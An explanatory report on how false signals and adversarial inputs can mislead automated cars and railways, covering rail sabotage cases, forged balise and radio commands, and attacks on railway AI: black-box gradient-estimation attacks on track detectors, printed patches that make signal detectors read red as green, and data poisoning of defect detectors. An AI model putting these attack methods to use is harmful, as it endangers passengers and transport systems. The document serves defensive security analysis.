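The detector can wait for several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm. If errors in different frames were independent, requiring three would reduce false alarms to about one in 28,000 hours (36,000 × 0.001³ = 0.000036 an hour). But a fence or reflection that confuses the detector usually stays in view. If errors come in runs of ten frames, the 36 suspicious frames an hour form 3.6 runs, and each run triggers a false alarm. Real detectors will fall somewhere between these two cases. Waiting also delays the car's response, and at 60 km/h it travels 5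 metres in the 0.3 seconds that three frames take.

Another approach is to run the check less often. MIRAGE, which detects false emergency-braking messages between cars, runs only when an emergency-braking message arrives. In simulation it detected 88.3% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 0.9%. If it checked ten messages a second, the same rate would produce 324 false alarms an hour.

Because attacks are rare, nearly all alarms will be false. André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity said in a VehicleSec keynote that confirmed security incidents with cars remain largely limited to theft and engine tuning. Suppose a car faces one sensor attack in every 100,000 hours of driving, which is probably an overestimate. A detector that raises 36 false alarms an hour would raise 3.6 million for each real attack, even if it detected every attack.

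### What the car should do after an alarm

Every response has its own risk. Sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stops in a motorway lane is a hazard to everyone behind it. If p is the probability that an alarm is real, stopping makes sense only when

p × harm avoided > (1 − p) × harm caused by an unneeded stop.

With 3.6 million false alarms per attack, stopping at every alarm would be justified only if an attack were about 3.6 million times as harmful as an unneeded stop. Milder responses need less certainty, so a car could first slow down, leave more space ahead or stop relying on the suspect sensor, and pull over only if the conflict continues. GuardAI is studying infrared images as a fallback when an attack affects the ordinary camera image, but some camera attacks also use infrared.

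A fallback limits the harm when perception fails, but the car still needs enough trustworthy data, including its own position, to carry it out. A Level 2 car can hand control back to its driver, but a driverless taxi must reach a safe stop by itself. An attacker who learns what triggers this fallback can force the taxi to stop.

A car depends less on detecting attacks if it limits how strongly it reacts to any single source. MIRAGE caps the braking that a message can cause, using a model of how drivers normally follow the car ahead. The cap applies even when the detector misses the attack, and the whole system reduced the average severity of braking by 75% in simulation. Capping the braking for a real pedestrian would be dangerous, so this works best for warnings that the car's own sensors can confirm before it brakes harder.

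## How have trains been stopped or misled by false signals?

False signals have stopped trains in service in the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. The signals went through conventional control channels, such as track circuits or radio, and did not cause errors in any AI model. These cases matter for automated railways because automatic trains get their position, permission to move and emergency commands through the same kinds of channel as trains with drivers. A train without staff may also take longer to restart, since nobody on board can look at the track ahead or talk to the traffic controller.

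### Empty track that read as occupied

Early on 15 September 2026, as the day's timetable was starting up, sections of track across the centre and east of the Netherlands showed as occupied because someone had laid pipes and cables on the rails. Metal that connects the two rails has the same effect on a track circuit as a train's axles. The signals turned red and controllers could not release the track, according to a statement from ProRail, the company that manages the Dutch tracks, carried by Blik op Nieuws' *ProRail*. The signalling worked as designed, and the saboteurs did not need to break into a computer.

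Train travel was virtually impossible in most of the affected area until crews cleared the tracks at about 3 pm, according to The Straits Times' *Dutch rail network crippled by suspected sabotage*, which put the number of affected places at around 30. Prosecutors later put it at 35, Metro's *Twee aanhoudingen voor spoorsabotage op Prinsjesdag* (2026) reports. IamExpat's *Two arrested over Dutch rail sabotage that disrupted 44.000 journeys* cites a government reply of 28 October that lists 40 disruptions and includes an estimate by the train operator NS that they prevented more than 44,000 passenger journeys, or about 1,100 per disruption. Trains in the wrong places then caused cancellations and overcrowding for several more days.

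The counts may differ partly because the saboteurs came back. Metro's *Nieuwe spoorstoringen door sabotage op dezelfde plekken* (2026) reports that new objects appeared where crews had cleared the track that morning, and that ProRail then watched those places by camera and sent out extra patrols. Clearing the objects was slow because a track circuit shows only which section has a fault. Metro's *ProRail* (2026) explains that crews had to search a whole stretch of line for each pipe and wore gloves to preserve evidence for the police.

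The red signals kept trains from running into the obstacles at full speed, but a train near Steenwijk still hit some of the material. Nobody was hurt, because the train was already running slowly under a special instruction from traffic control. Level crossings also stayed closed and held up road traffic. The material both caused false signals and physically obstructed the track. Fail-safe design does not fully protect against a heavy object on the rails or a train that has permission to pass a red signal.

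ProRail thinks the people responsible probably knew how the safety systems work. On 12 November police arrested a man and a woman whom they suspect of telling people at a meeting how to cause such disruptions. Blik op Nieuws' *Aanhoudingen in onderzoek naar spoorincidenten Prinsjesdag* (2026) reports that both went free the same day because the suspicion was not strong enough to ask a judge to hold them, but remain suspects. Police later arrested a third suspect, a 56-year-old man from Deurne, and seized his phone. He is also free but remains a suspect, and the investigation continues, according to Omroep Brabant's *Spoorsabotage op Prinsjesdag*. The motive is still unclear.

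A false "occupied" is easy to produce because the circuit treats any loss of current at the relay as a train. A false "clear" is much harder because current would have to keep reaching the relay while a real train's axles divert it. An attacker would have to feed the relay from elsewhere or corrupt the equipment that reads it. The lightning damage behind the Wenzhou collision showed that a false "clear" can happen.

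### Radio commands that anyone could send

In August 2023 intruders stopped trains in Poland by broadcasting the "radio-stop" command, which makes any train that receives it brake. The command was a set sequence of tones sent over the trains' voice radio, and the trains did not check who had sent it. Athar and colleagues note that the attackers reportedly did this without accessing the railway's office computers. They conclude that an old command channel can keep its full power over trains long after its security has become outdated.

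Such a channel has no password because people may die if a train ignores a genuine emergency command over an expired key or a garbled message, whereas obeying a false command makes them late. A designer who considers only accidents will therefore make the command as easy to accept as possible. That choice looks worse when someone sends false commands on purpose, because the attacker can repeat them and every train within range may react.

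Taiwan had a similar disruption on 5 April 2026, when a false alarm stopped four high-speed trains for 48 minutes. It stopped fewer trains than the Dutch disruption, but a high-speed line has little room for trains to pass one that has stopped.

In the United States, freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that reports brake pressure to the locomotive by radio and can apply the brakes from the rear when the driver commands it. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory on a flaw in this radio link, catalogued as CVE-2025-1727. The link protects its messages with a checksum, a number computed from the message that reveals transmission errors. Anyone who knows the formula can compute a valid checksum for a forged message, so the checksum does not show that a brake command came from the locomotive.

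CISA warned that a forged command could stop a train suddenly or cause its brakes to fail. The risk of brake failure makes this case more worrying than the Polish one, since it would leave the train in an unsafe state. The advisory described a weakness but did not report an attack on a train. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that the industry had known of the problem for 20 years.

### A false balise at the station

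Balises can mislead a train in more ways than a stop command can, because they send data that the train uses in its calculations. A balise has no power supply of its own. The antenna of a passing train powers it for a fraction of a second, and it replies with a short message that the train must be able to read even at 500 km/h. That leaves no time for an exchange in which the balise could prove its identity. Lim, Temple and colleagues (2017) point out in *Data Integrity Threats and Countermeasures in Railway Spot Transmission Systems* that the European standard includes check bits against accidental errors, but that its designers never seriously considered deliberate corruption of the data.

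They simulated a driverless metro train that uses balises to stop at a platform. Five balises stand 100, 64, 36, 16 and 4 metres before the stopping point, and a sixth marks the point itself. The platform has screen doors, so the train has to stop within 0.3 metres of the right place. At each balise, its computer works out the braking it needs as

a = v² / (2 × d),

where v is the speed and d is the distance left. It then corrects this for how strongly the train has actually been slowing. At 10 metres per second and 100 metres from the stopping point, the formula gives 0.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking.

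If an attacker has reprogrammed the first balise to report that only 4 metres remain, the formula gives a required deceleration of 12.5 metres per second squared. The simulated train can manage only 1, so the computer applies the brakes fully. Stopping from that speed takes 50 metres, plus a few more while the brakes respond, and in the simulation the train stopped 43.9 metres short of the stopping point. Unless a person took over, it would have to creep forward in at least 44 moves of less than a metre each while the trains behind waited.

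An obvious remedy is to authenticate the messages. Lim and colleagues designed a cryptographic tag that fits into 12 bits already present in every message, so the message stays the same length and the balises can stay as they are. A train can then detect and discard an altered message from the first balise. But it still lacks the information it needed at that point, so it overshoots by 1.3 metres, as it does when the balise is missing, presumably because it adjusts its brakes too late.

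Authentication also fails if the attacker copies the first balise's genuine message onto the second, because the tag is valid even though the position is wrong. The copy then makes the software divide by zero, because it divides by the distance between one reported position and the next. The train stopped 21.8 metres short when the researchers had it respond to this error by braking fully, and 4.2 metres short when they had it ignore the repeated position.

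Additional control logic solved the problem in the simulation. The train carries a list of balise locations and estimates its own position from wheel and radar sensors. When a balise is missing, or its message doesn't fit the estimate, the train can correct the position or switch to a more cautious way of braking. It then slows quickly and creeps to the final balise, which takes longer but needs little information.

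| Attack | No protection | Authentication only | Authentication and control logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| First balise reports that the train has nearly arrived | 43.9 m short | 1.3 m too far | Within 0.23 m |
| First balise's message copied onto the second | 4.2 m or 21.8 m short | No improvement | Within 0.23 m |

The simulation covers one braking method at one station. It assumes that the train's own sensors are trustworthy and that the attacker can't move a balise. The finding that authentication needs a plan for what to do after rejecting a message seems likely to hold more widely, since any control system that discards a message has to act without it.

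Researchers disagree about how much protection the tag gives. It has only 12 bits, so a forged message with a guessed tag has a 1 in 4,096 chance of being accepted. Lim and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because an attacker has no way to test guesses. Darowski and colleagues, however, consider it computationally feasible to find two messages with the same tag, and note that an attacker could learn something about a message's content by watching how trains react to it. They rate the tag as making forgery only slightly harder.

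The two teams also disagree about how much harm a false balise can do. Lim and colleagues expected delays and damage to the operator's reputation, while Darowski and colleagues think forged balise messages could easily lead to deaths. They differ mostly because they considered different settings. At the metro platform, the balise helps the train stop accurately, while on a main line with ETCS Level 1, it can carry the movement authority.

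### Scoring 191 risks on Europe's railways

Darowski and colleagues analysed the whole European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which combines ETCS with its radio link and optional automatic driving. They divided it into 37 functions, such as braking, door control and movement authorities. For each function, they considered the worst that could happen if an attacker read, falsified or blocked its data. They rated the harm to safety, finances, legal compliance and train service separately. For safety, a single death is enough for the highest level of harm.

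They then rated the effort of each attack by adding up scores for time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment. A total of up to 9 is "basic", 10 to 13 is "enhanced-basic", 14 to 19 is "moderate", 20 to 24 is "high", and anything above that is "beyond high". They rated jamming a balise as basic. Installing a false one was moderate, because the attacker needs special equipment and may have to spend a suspicious amount of time beside the track. Changing a balise's internal software was high.

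Some attacks require others first. Forging a radio message, for example, may require stealing a key. The researchers map these steps in attack trees, diagrams with the final attack at the root and the preparatory steps as branches. They add up the effort scores along a branch to get the total effort for that route, then combine it with the harm to get a risk level. An easy attack has a very high risk if it can kill, but a low risk if it delays one train by a few minutes.

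With only the mandatory protections and no automatic driving, 68 of the 191 risks were very high. The table shows how this number changes with further protections and with a complete move to Level 2:

| Protections | Very high risks, mixed levels | Very high risks, Level 2 only |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory only | 68 | 35 |
| Plus the optional ERTMS measures and the new 5G-based radio | 48 | 25 |
| Plus further proposals from researchers | 27 | 9 |

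Darowski and colleagues rank a complete move to Level 2 first because, on its own, it leaves 35 very high risks, compared with 48 on a mixed network with all the optional measures. It leaves fewer mainly because trains then receive movement authorities by radio, which engineers can protect with modern cryptography, instead of from balises, which are much harder to protect. Level 2 also removes two other trackside devices that send data to trains at Level 1.

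Even a balise that reports only a position can be dangerous. If false balises gradually shift a train's calculated position backwards, the train will brake too late and may pass a red signal or hit the buffers at the end of the line. The train's odometry limits the size of such a shift but can't rule one out. According to Lim and colleagues, ETCS requires a train's own position measurement to be accurate to within 5 metres plus 5% of the distance since the last reference point. After 1 kilometre that is 55 metres, so a smaller false shift might not look wrong.

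Linking, which triggers an emergency stop when a balise is missing, does not protect against an extra balise or a false message from a balise in the expected place. Darowski and colleagues propose that trains also stop for unexpected balises. They note that an attacker can switch off linking altogether by triggering the exception for known interference.

The other persistent problem is the GSM-R radio link. Equipment for listening to, jamming or imitating GSM networks is easy to get, so without additional protection all three attacks rank as basic. The railway's own encryption layer raises the effort for listening and forging by one class, but its cipher is outdated. The 5G-based successor should make forgery far harder, but it can't prevent jamming, because an attacker can drown out a signal without decrypting it.

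A railway can set a train to brake or carry on when it loses the radio link. If it brakes, anyone with a jammer can stop it, and if it carries on, a jammer can keep an emergency message from reaching it. Nine very high risks remain even with every protection in place. All are jamming or attempts to overload the network with data, and the harm they do is disruption.

Automatic driving changed the results little. It added one high risk in each case: cutting an onboard cable at the moment that would leave the motors running. This attack is hardly realistic, because ETCS could still apply the brakes. An attacker who can falsify brake commands can already cause a disaster on a train with a driver, so being able to apply full power as well doesn't raise the score. But the analysis covers only automatic driving with fixed rules and no machine vision, and it excludes the interlocking, so it can't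 show whether a driverless train with AI-based obstacle detection is riskier.

The numbers in the table are best used to compare designs, because they are expert ratings and the team did not test any of the attacks on a railway. Darowski and colleagues acknowledge that counting trees also gives extra weight to a threat that can be prepared in many ways. One jamming attack can appear a dozen times in their list. The ranking of Level 2 seems fairly safe from this problem because it follows from what the balises do, but the exact drop from 68 to 35 means little by itself.

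### When a safe stop is what the attacker wants

In all of these cases except the American flaw, the false signal led to a stop or to braking. Railways design their equipment to respond this way because a train, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop safely wherever it is, and braking is the choice least likely to kill anyone when a message is missing, inconsistent or alarming. An attacker can therefore cause a delay without understanding much of the system, and the more readily trains stop, the easier this becomes.

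When Darowski and colleagues scored the protections, they found that linking and radio supervision turn a possible collision into a delay, but the risk often stayed very high because the attack was easy and could halt a whole line. They regard this as a shortcoming of their method, which comes from the car industry, and call for a scale made for railways. They are right that the method hides something important, because a protection that leads to cancelled trains instead of deaths has achieved most of its purpose, even if the network is just as easy to halt as before.

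Still, delays can be dangerous. Passengers may be stuck in trains between stations. Controllers have to direct traffic by hand and may let a train through a section the signalling has closed, as they did with the Steenwijk train. If false stops become frequent, staff may also start to expect the next red signal to be false.

Reducing the disruption requires different measures from preventing collisions. Signed radio commands would make false stop commands harder to send, but genuine ones must still get through in an emergency. Equipment that locates short circuits more precisely would save crews much of the search. Darowski and colleagues recommend backup communication links and less centralised control, so that a single failure cannot stop a whole network. None of these measures would have kept the Dutch saboteurs off the track, and cameras and patrols can cover only a small part of its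 length of about 7,000 kilometres.

### What would have to fail for a collision

A false signal is dangerous when it permits something. It has to make the line seem clear, extend a movement authority, place the train further back than it is, or suppress a command to stop. Each channel has a dangerous error of this kind, and each has something that stands in its way:

| Channel | False signal that causes a stop | False signal that could cause a collision | Main obstacle for the attacker |
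|---|---|---|---|
| Track circuit | Empty section reads as occupied | Occupied section reads as clear | The train's own axles cut off the current |
| Emergency radio | Forged stop command | Jamming that hides a real stop command | Trains that brake when they lose the link, if the railway has chosen this |
| Balise | Missing balise, or a position too far ahead | A position too far back, or at Level 1 a false authority | Linking and the train's odometry |
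| ETCS radio | Jamming | Forged movement authority | Secret keys that authenticate each message |

An attacker has to overcome several obstacles. To cause harm with a forged movement authority at Level 2, for example, the attacker needs a valid key or a way around the encryption, and must send a message that fits the train's current position and the track ahead. The forged authority must also send the train somewhere dangerous, such as a section with another train in it. On an empty line, the only effect would be that the train entered track it was not cleared to use.

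The trackside equipment would then detect the train entering a section that the interlocking had not set for it. Controllers could send an emergency stop, so the attack succeeds only if they notice too late or the attacker also blocks that message. A driver might see the other train, though often too late to stop. A driverless line lacks this last check unless another system monitors the track.

These failures can have a common cause. The same stolen key might let an attacker extend a train's movement authority and interfere with later messages, and radio jamming can hide an emergency command from several trains at once. Separate channels therefore help most when they share neither keys nor equipment, as with a track circuit that detects the train by its axles and a radio link that carries its movement authority.

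Trams and older equipment may have far fewer of these layers. In the Polish city of Łódź in 2008, somebody reportedly used a modified remote control to operate tram points, the movable rails that switch a tram between tracks. Athar and colleagues list the event as a derailment. The false command did not pass through any system that would have responded by stopping the tram. Points have to be set one way or the other, and if they move at the wrong moment, the tram may leave the rails before the driver can brake.

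## Can the AI used on railways be misled?

Railway AI can probably be misled, as the AI in automated cars can, because both use the same kinds of neural network. Hardly anyone has tested this on railway AI, and there seems to be no published account of an attack on a railway AI system in service. The false signals that have stopped trains so far went through equipment that doesn't use machine learning. The harm from an attack on railway AI would depend on what the AI is used for, and most railways use it for little that affects safety.

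### What is in service and what is on trial

Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), from the train maker Alstom, write in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that railways currently use AI only where safety doesn't depend on it. They give obstacle detection as an example of a task where railways don't use AI. The uses they describe include predicting faults in track circuits and in the motors that move points, and finding wheel defects in photographs.

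*Deep Learning-Based Train Obstacle Detection Technology* (2025), from Beijing Jiaotong University, reports that some Chinese metros have deployed deep learning to detect obstacles. This conflicts with the Alstom team's account, perhaps because that team mainly has European approval rules in mind. The Beijing paper tests the Intelligent Train Eye, which uses cameras, lidar and radar to locate the train, check the track and read signals when the normal signalling fails. Without such a system, trains must then slow to below 25 km/h or stop. To exploit the system in this fallback role, an attacker would first have to disable the normal signalling or wait for it to fail.

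The Intelligent Train Eye passed most of its tests. These included "black-box" tests, which here means checking its outputs against the requirements, not attacking it. According to the paper, the system still needs extensive validation before it can replace drivers.

Siemens is field-testing perception systems in daily operation. Siemens Mobility's *Perception systems for railways* describes one system on trains and another that watches the track beside platforms with lidar. The platform system distinguishes trains from people and boxes, and can trigger a safety response through communications-based train control, the radio-based signalling used on many metros. Siemens doesn't say whether the software that classifies objects uses machine learning.

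Fully automated metros have existed since 1983, long before deep learning, and they run on dedicated tracks that few people or objects can get onto. On open track, driverless trains need to detect obstacles automatically, especially people, as Tagiew, Wunderlich and colleagues note in *RailGoerl24* (2025). Zeller and Schnitzer describe safe.trAIn, a German project that has studied how a driverless regional train using AI for this task could win approval.

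Dispatchers still do most train rescheduling by hand, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Train Timetable Rescheduling with Graph Representation* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The machine-learning alternatives are mainly research systems tested in simulation.

### Seeing a person 1.4 kilometres away

A car can often stop within the range of its sensors, or steer around an obstacle. A train can't swerve, and steel wheels have little grip on steel rails. If it brakes at a constant rate a from speed v, its stopping distance is

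d = v² / (2 × a).

A train travelling at 160 km/h (44.4 metres per second) and braking at an assumed 0.7 metres per second squared needs about 1,410 metres to stop (44.4² / 1.4). Each second of delay before braking adds 44 metres.

At that distance, a person 1.8 metres tall is less than 3 pixels high in a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels. A telephoto lens with eight times the focal length would make the person about 20 pixels high, but it covers only a narrow strip and can't show what is around a bend. If a system detects people at 300 metres, the train can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 74 km/h or less. Obstacle detection is easier on a metro partly because a train travelling at 60 km/h stops in about 200 metres at the same braking rate.

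At these distances, an attacker would have to hide an obstacle for about 20 seconds to keep a 160 km/h train from detecting it until it is 500 metres away. Even with braking, the train would then hit it at nearly 130 km/h. A printed pattern seems poorly suited to this, because even through the telephoto lens a patch a metre wide covers only about 11 pixels at 1.4 kilometres, too few for fine detail. The pattern would become clearer as the train approached, but hiding the obstacle would matter less by then because the train could no longer stop in time.

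A train's fixed route helps both attackers and railway operators. Attackers know where the camera will pass and at what angle, so a pattern has to work from fewer viewpoints than one aimed at cars. But operators know which strip of ground to watch and can compare it with a stored map. *From Point Clouds to Predictive Maintenance*, a review of railway monitoring, describes a lidar method by Qu and others that fits a flat surface to the track bed and groups nearby points to find obstacles. Such a system still counts an object as an obstacle even if a neural network would misclassify it, but false lidar points could fool it.

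A false obstacle is less dangerous on a railway than on a road. The signalling keeps the next train well back, so sudden braking is unlikely to cause a rear-end collision. Trains can therefore respond to doubtful detections more readily than cars can, but an attacker could exploit this to stop trains.

### Attacks on track detection

A camera system also has to work out which rails its own train will follow. *Train Ego-Path Detection on Railway Tracks Using End-to-End Deep Learning* (Laurent, 2024) describes a neural network that picks out this path at a junction with many tracks. On test images, its result matched the correct path with an intersection over union (IoU) of 97.5%. If an attack shifted the path onto the neighbouring track, the software might ignore a person standing in front of the train. An accurate train position, combined with a map of the route set by the signalling, would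 provide a check on the detected path.

The clearest evidence that attacks can disrupt railway perception comes from *Robustness Evaluation of Rail Track Detection Models Under Natural and Adversarial Disturbances* by Cui, Zheng and colleagues (2025). They developed two black-box attacks, StrRS and DAG-NES, against object detection models and combined each with simulated disturbances such as rain, snow or fog.

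The second attack's name suggests that it uses natural evolution strategies, a standard way to estimate a gradient from a model's outputs alone. The attacker creates n random patterns uᵢ, adds each to the image x and also subtracts it, and compares the losses:

gradient ≈ Σ [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)] × uᵢ / (2nσ),

where σ sets the strength of the patterns. If adding a pattern hurts the model more than subtracting it, the attacker moves the image in that direction, then repeats the process. The "RS" in StrRS probably stands for random search, which tries random changes and keeps those that work.

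The table shows the average drop in four performance measures. Recall is the share of real objects that the model finds, and mAP combines missed and false detections into one score. The table gives mAP under both a loose and a strict overlap requirement.

| Measure | Weather and StrRS | Weather and DAG-NES |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.34% | 38.72% |
| Recall | 90.18% | 61.90% |
| mAP, loose overlap | 87.20% | 54.43% |
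| mAP, strict overlap | 88.81% | 62.96% |

If these are proportional drops, a model that normally finds 90 out of 100 tracks would find about 9 under StrRS. But the figures combine the effects of the attack and the weather, so they don't show how much the attack alone contributed. Both attacks also appear to alter image files, whereas a real attacker would have to change what the camera sees or break into the train's computers. The results support the view that these networks are as fragile as those in cars, but they are little help in judging the risk to a moving train.

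An attacker could also use public data to prepare a transfer attack, because railway models that share data or components with other models may share their weaknesses. *Railway Artificial Intelligence Learning Benchmark (RAIL-BENCH)* (2026) trained its three track detection models first on RailSem19, the image collection that Laurent extended. It also tested general-purpose object detectors, matching their "traffic light" category to railway signals.

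Road traffic lights are the nearest parallel to railway signals. In *Fool the Stoplight*, Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025) placed a printed patch under each light and made detectors report red as green. They tested printed patches on a mobile traffic light in a laboratory and on fixed lights in a test area. Lefebvre Renard and colleagues reproduce an example of an attack on "signaling classification" from earlier work, but report no test on a train. A misread signal would matter most where a camera reads signals instead of a driver and no train protection system enforces the red light. At ETCS Level 2, the train gets its movement authority by radio, so a patch on a signal would not change that authority.

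Lefebvre Renard and colleagues suggest building networks with a limited Lipschitz constant K, so that the output can change by at most K times the size of the change to the input. That size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If K is 1 and an obstacle's score is 0.3 above the alarm threshold, no change smaller than 0.3 can suppress the alarm. Where the margin is too small, the system can switch to a fallback or ask a person. However, a patch that changes 1,000 pixel values by 0.5 each has a size of about 16, far above the 0.3 limit in this example. The method therefore works better against faint disturbances across the whole image than against conspicuous stickers.

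### Hiding a defect from an inspection system

A track defect that inspection AI misses can lead to an accident later, and falsely reported defects would cause unnecessary speed limits and repairs. Inspection may also come to share equipment with driving. In *Leveraging Autonomous Train Operation Cameras for Rail Track Monitoring*, Miltiadous (2025) investigated whether the forward cameras on automated trains can find track defects, which would reduce the need for costly inspection vehicles. The same camera fault or attack could then affect both driving and inspection.

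There seem to be no published attacks on rail defect detectors. An attacker would gain little from a physical attack, since anyone who can paint a pattern on a rail can also damage the rail. Falsifying the data on its way to the maintenance office would affect many more places at once. Athar and colleagues count remote diagnostics, suppliers' access and AI-enabled monitoring among the most consequential targets on an automated railway. Other inspections, and track circuits that detect some broken rails, limit how long a false "no defect" result would go unnoticed.

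Data poisoning could have a longer-lasting effect. An attacker could relabel pictures of cracked rails as undamaged before the model trains on them. Where railways train a model together by exchanging model updates instead of raw data, one dishonest participant could send harmful updates.

FIU News' *How poisoned data can trick AI and how to stop it* describes a hypothetical attack in which someone shines a red laser at a station camera. The system mistakes the laser for a train's brake light and records the platform as occupied. It gradually learns to treat the laser as a valid sign of a train, which delays other trains. The attack works only if the system keeps learning from unchecked observations, so a railway can prevent it by keeping the model fixed in service and checking its training data.

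### One false delay on a single-track line

A rescheduling system uses trains' positions, current delays and expected arrival times to decide which train goes first. Some delay forecasts model the timetable as a chain of events in which one train's departure depends on another's arrival. Others learn from past data. *RSTGCN* (Chowdhury, Koley and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph neural network of this second kind, developed to support scheduling and dispatching. In the tests on road traffic forecasts described earlier, the damage was greater where measuring points had fewer neighbours. Most railway stations have only a few neighbours, so forecasts for them may be similarly exposed, though those tests did not cover railways.

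A made-up case shows how a false delay can cause a real one. An express and a freight train approach a single-track section from opposite ends. The express is due at 10:00 and needs 4 minutes to pass through. The freight train is ready at 9:58 and needs 12. The scheduler chooses the order with the least total waiting:

| What the scheduler believes | Waiting if the express goes first | Waiting if the freight train goes first |
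|---|---|---|
| Express on time | Freight train, 6 minutes | Express, 10 minutes |
| Express 8 minutes late | Freight train, 14 minutes | Express, 2 minutes |

With correct data, the express goes first. If an attacker falsely reports that it is 8 minutes late, the scheduler sends the freight train in first, at 9:58. The express then arrives on time and waits 10 minutes. Any false delay of more than 2 minutes would change the order.

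The delay then spreads to every train that depends on the express, reduced by any slack in the timetable:

delay passed on = max(0, delay − slack).

If the express has 6 spare minutes at its destination before it turns back, its return trip starts 4 minutes late. It may then miss its slot on the single track and hold up another train.

In this example, the railway could detect the false report, because at 9:58 the express is only two minutes away and track circuits may already show a train on the approach. Unlike the I-SIG traffic lights, which had no independent data on the cars, a railway scheduler can often check reports against the signalling. A forecast for a train still an hour away, or a false report that its crew is late, is harder to check.

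Learned schedulers read the same data but choose a plan differently. Yue and colleagues represent the timetable as a graph, which a neural network uses to build a new plan step by step. The method ensures that the plan is feasible, and a simple search then improves it. *Learning-based model predictive control for passenger-oriented train rescheduling with flexible train composition* (2025) uses trained networks for the yes-or-no choices and a conventional optimiser, which respects the constraints, for continuous values such as times. In both designs, a plan based on a false delay can satisfy every rule and still be bad. The "robustness guarantee" in a later paper by Yue, Jin and colleagues, *A Learning-Based Approach for Train Timetable Rescheduling With Robustness Guarantee*, concerns ordinary disturbances to the timetable, not attacks.

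Railways have another reason to be cautious about learned schedulers. *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* (Castagna, Zahlner et al., 2026), whose co-authors include staff of the Swiss Federal Railways, notes that reinforcement learning often does worse than conventional optimisation. The paper's method nearly doubled the number of trains that reached their destinations compared with simple rules and earlier learning methods, but the study did not set out to test it against an attacker. There seem to be no published poisoning or false-data attacks on learned train dispatching, so the evidence of danger comes mainly from the comparison with road traffic.

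In 2021, hackers posted false messages about delayed and cancelled trains on station display boards in Iran, according to CPS-VO's *Hackers Disrupt Iran's Rail Service with Fake Delay Messages*. The state railway said train services were unaffected. The messages misled passengers and did not involve scheduling software.

### What interlocking would still prevent

A scheduler requests routes, and the interlocking grants or rejects them. If an attacker misled the scheduler into requesting a route for the express into the single-track section while the freight train was there, the interlocking would reject the request because the section was occupied and the routes conflicted. Train protection would then brake the express if it tried to pass the end of its movement authority. To cause a collision, the attacker would also have to defeat one of these systems or mislead the people who can override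 them.

Interlocking doesn't check whether a plan is sensible, so it can allow a series of safe movements that leaves two trains facing each other with no free track to move onto. Castagna and colleagues kept such deadlocks below 5% in their tests but did not eliminate them, even without an attacker. When a deadlock occurs, a person may have to reverse a train to free the line.

Interlocking also gives little protection if the AI that checks the track for obstacles is deceived. It registers which sections trains occupy, but a person or fallen tree doesn't normally trigger a track circuit. It can therefore grant a valid route towards a person the camera has missed. In this respect, a deceived obstacle detector is more dangerous than a deceived scheduler, even though the scheduler affects many more trains.

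The interlocking does not cover power control either. *Modeling and Detecting False Data Injection Attacks against Railway Traction Power Systems* (2017) studies metro trains that measure voltage and current to decide how much power to draw from the network or return to it. False measurements can make a train draw or return the wrong amount, and the effects can spread to other trains through the shared electricity supply. This control involves no AI, but the harm could be large. Power faults in Singapore in July 2015, which were not caused by an attack, affected almost half a million commuters.

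The protection also depends on the interlocking being sound. Athar and colleagues warn that railways increasingly connect computer-based interlockings to office networks for monitoring and maintenance. If an attacker could use the same supplier account to change both the scheduler and the interlocking, the interlocking would no longer be an independent check on the scheduler. Railways can reduce this risk by keeping the two on separate networks with separate access rights, and by letting the scheduler request routes but never change the rules for granting them.

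## What do road-vehicle standards and laws require?

A carmaker that wants to sell cars in Europe must show an approval authority that it has assessed the risk of cyberattack and tested its protections. But no rule seems to specify how reliably a car must recognise a stop sign with a sticker designed to fool it. Standards and laws classify dangerous behaviour by its cause, and attacks that work through a properly functioning sensor do not fit neatly into that classification.

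### Faults, surprises and attacks

If a car runs a stop sign because a faulty memory chip corrupted the camera image, the case falls under ISO 26262 (2018), the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning vehicle electronics. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The grade determines how strictly they must develop and test the parts involved.

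ISO 21448 (2022) covers functions that work as designed but aren't good enough for the conditions, such as sign recognition when low sun washes out a road sign. It also covers misuse that designers could have foreseen. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021), the standard for cybersecurity engineering throughout a vehicle's life, applies if someone puts a sticker on the sign to hide it from the software.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the safety of AI, mainly machine learning, in vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, the specification describes properties of AI systems that a company can use to argue convincingly that no unreasonable risk remains. It does not cover the development of AI outside the vehicle, such as the AI in a roadside camera that detects objects for passing cars, though developers can use it as a reference where no other guidance exists.

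Different faults in the same sign recogniser can fall under different standards. Missing signs with ordinary graffiti falls under ISO 21448, and road tests will probably reveal it. Road tests will almost certainly not reveal a fault that appears only when a sign carries a computed pattern, so the carmaker depends on its cybersecurity team to look for it.

None of the four standards is binding by itself. The main binding rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), which countries apply under a 1958 UN agreement on vehicle approval. It has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since June 2026, according to *UN R155 compliance*, a page by the vehicle security company VicOne. Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, notes in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements map closely to ISO/SAE 21434.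 But the regulation mentions the ISO standards only in a footnote, as examples of what an authority's staff should know, so a carmaker can comply by other means.

### Sensors in Regulation 155's threat list

A carmaker needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, that it has a system for managing cybersecurity. It also needs an approval for each type of vehicle, for which it must assess every threat in the regulation's Annex 5 and "any other relevant risk". Several entries in the annex resemble attacks on sensors and data feeds:

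| Threat in Annex 5 | Similar attack | Main countermeasure listed |
|---|---|---|
| "Spoofing of messages by impersonation", including GNSS and V2X messages | False satellite signals | Check that messages are authentic and unaltered |
| "Sybil attack" | Many imaginary cars | Store cryptographic keys securely |
| "Accepting information from an unreliable or untrusted source" | False traffic reports | Check that messages are authentic and unaltered |
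| "Interference with short range wireless systems or sensors" | Radar or lidar interference | Secure any system with remote access |
| "Manipulation of the information collected by a sensor" | Possibly a sticker or projected image | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |

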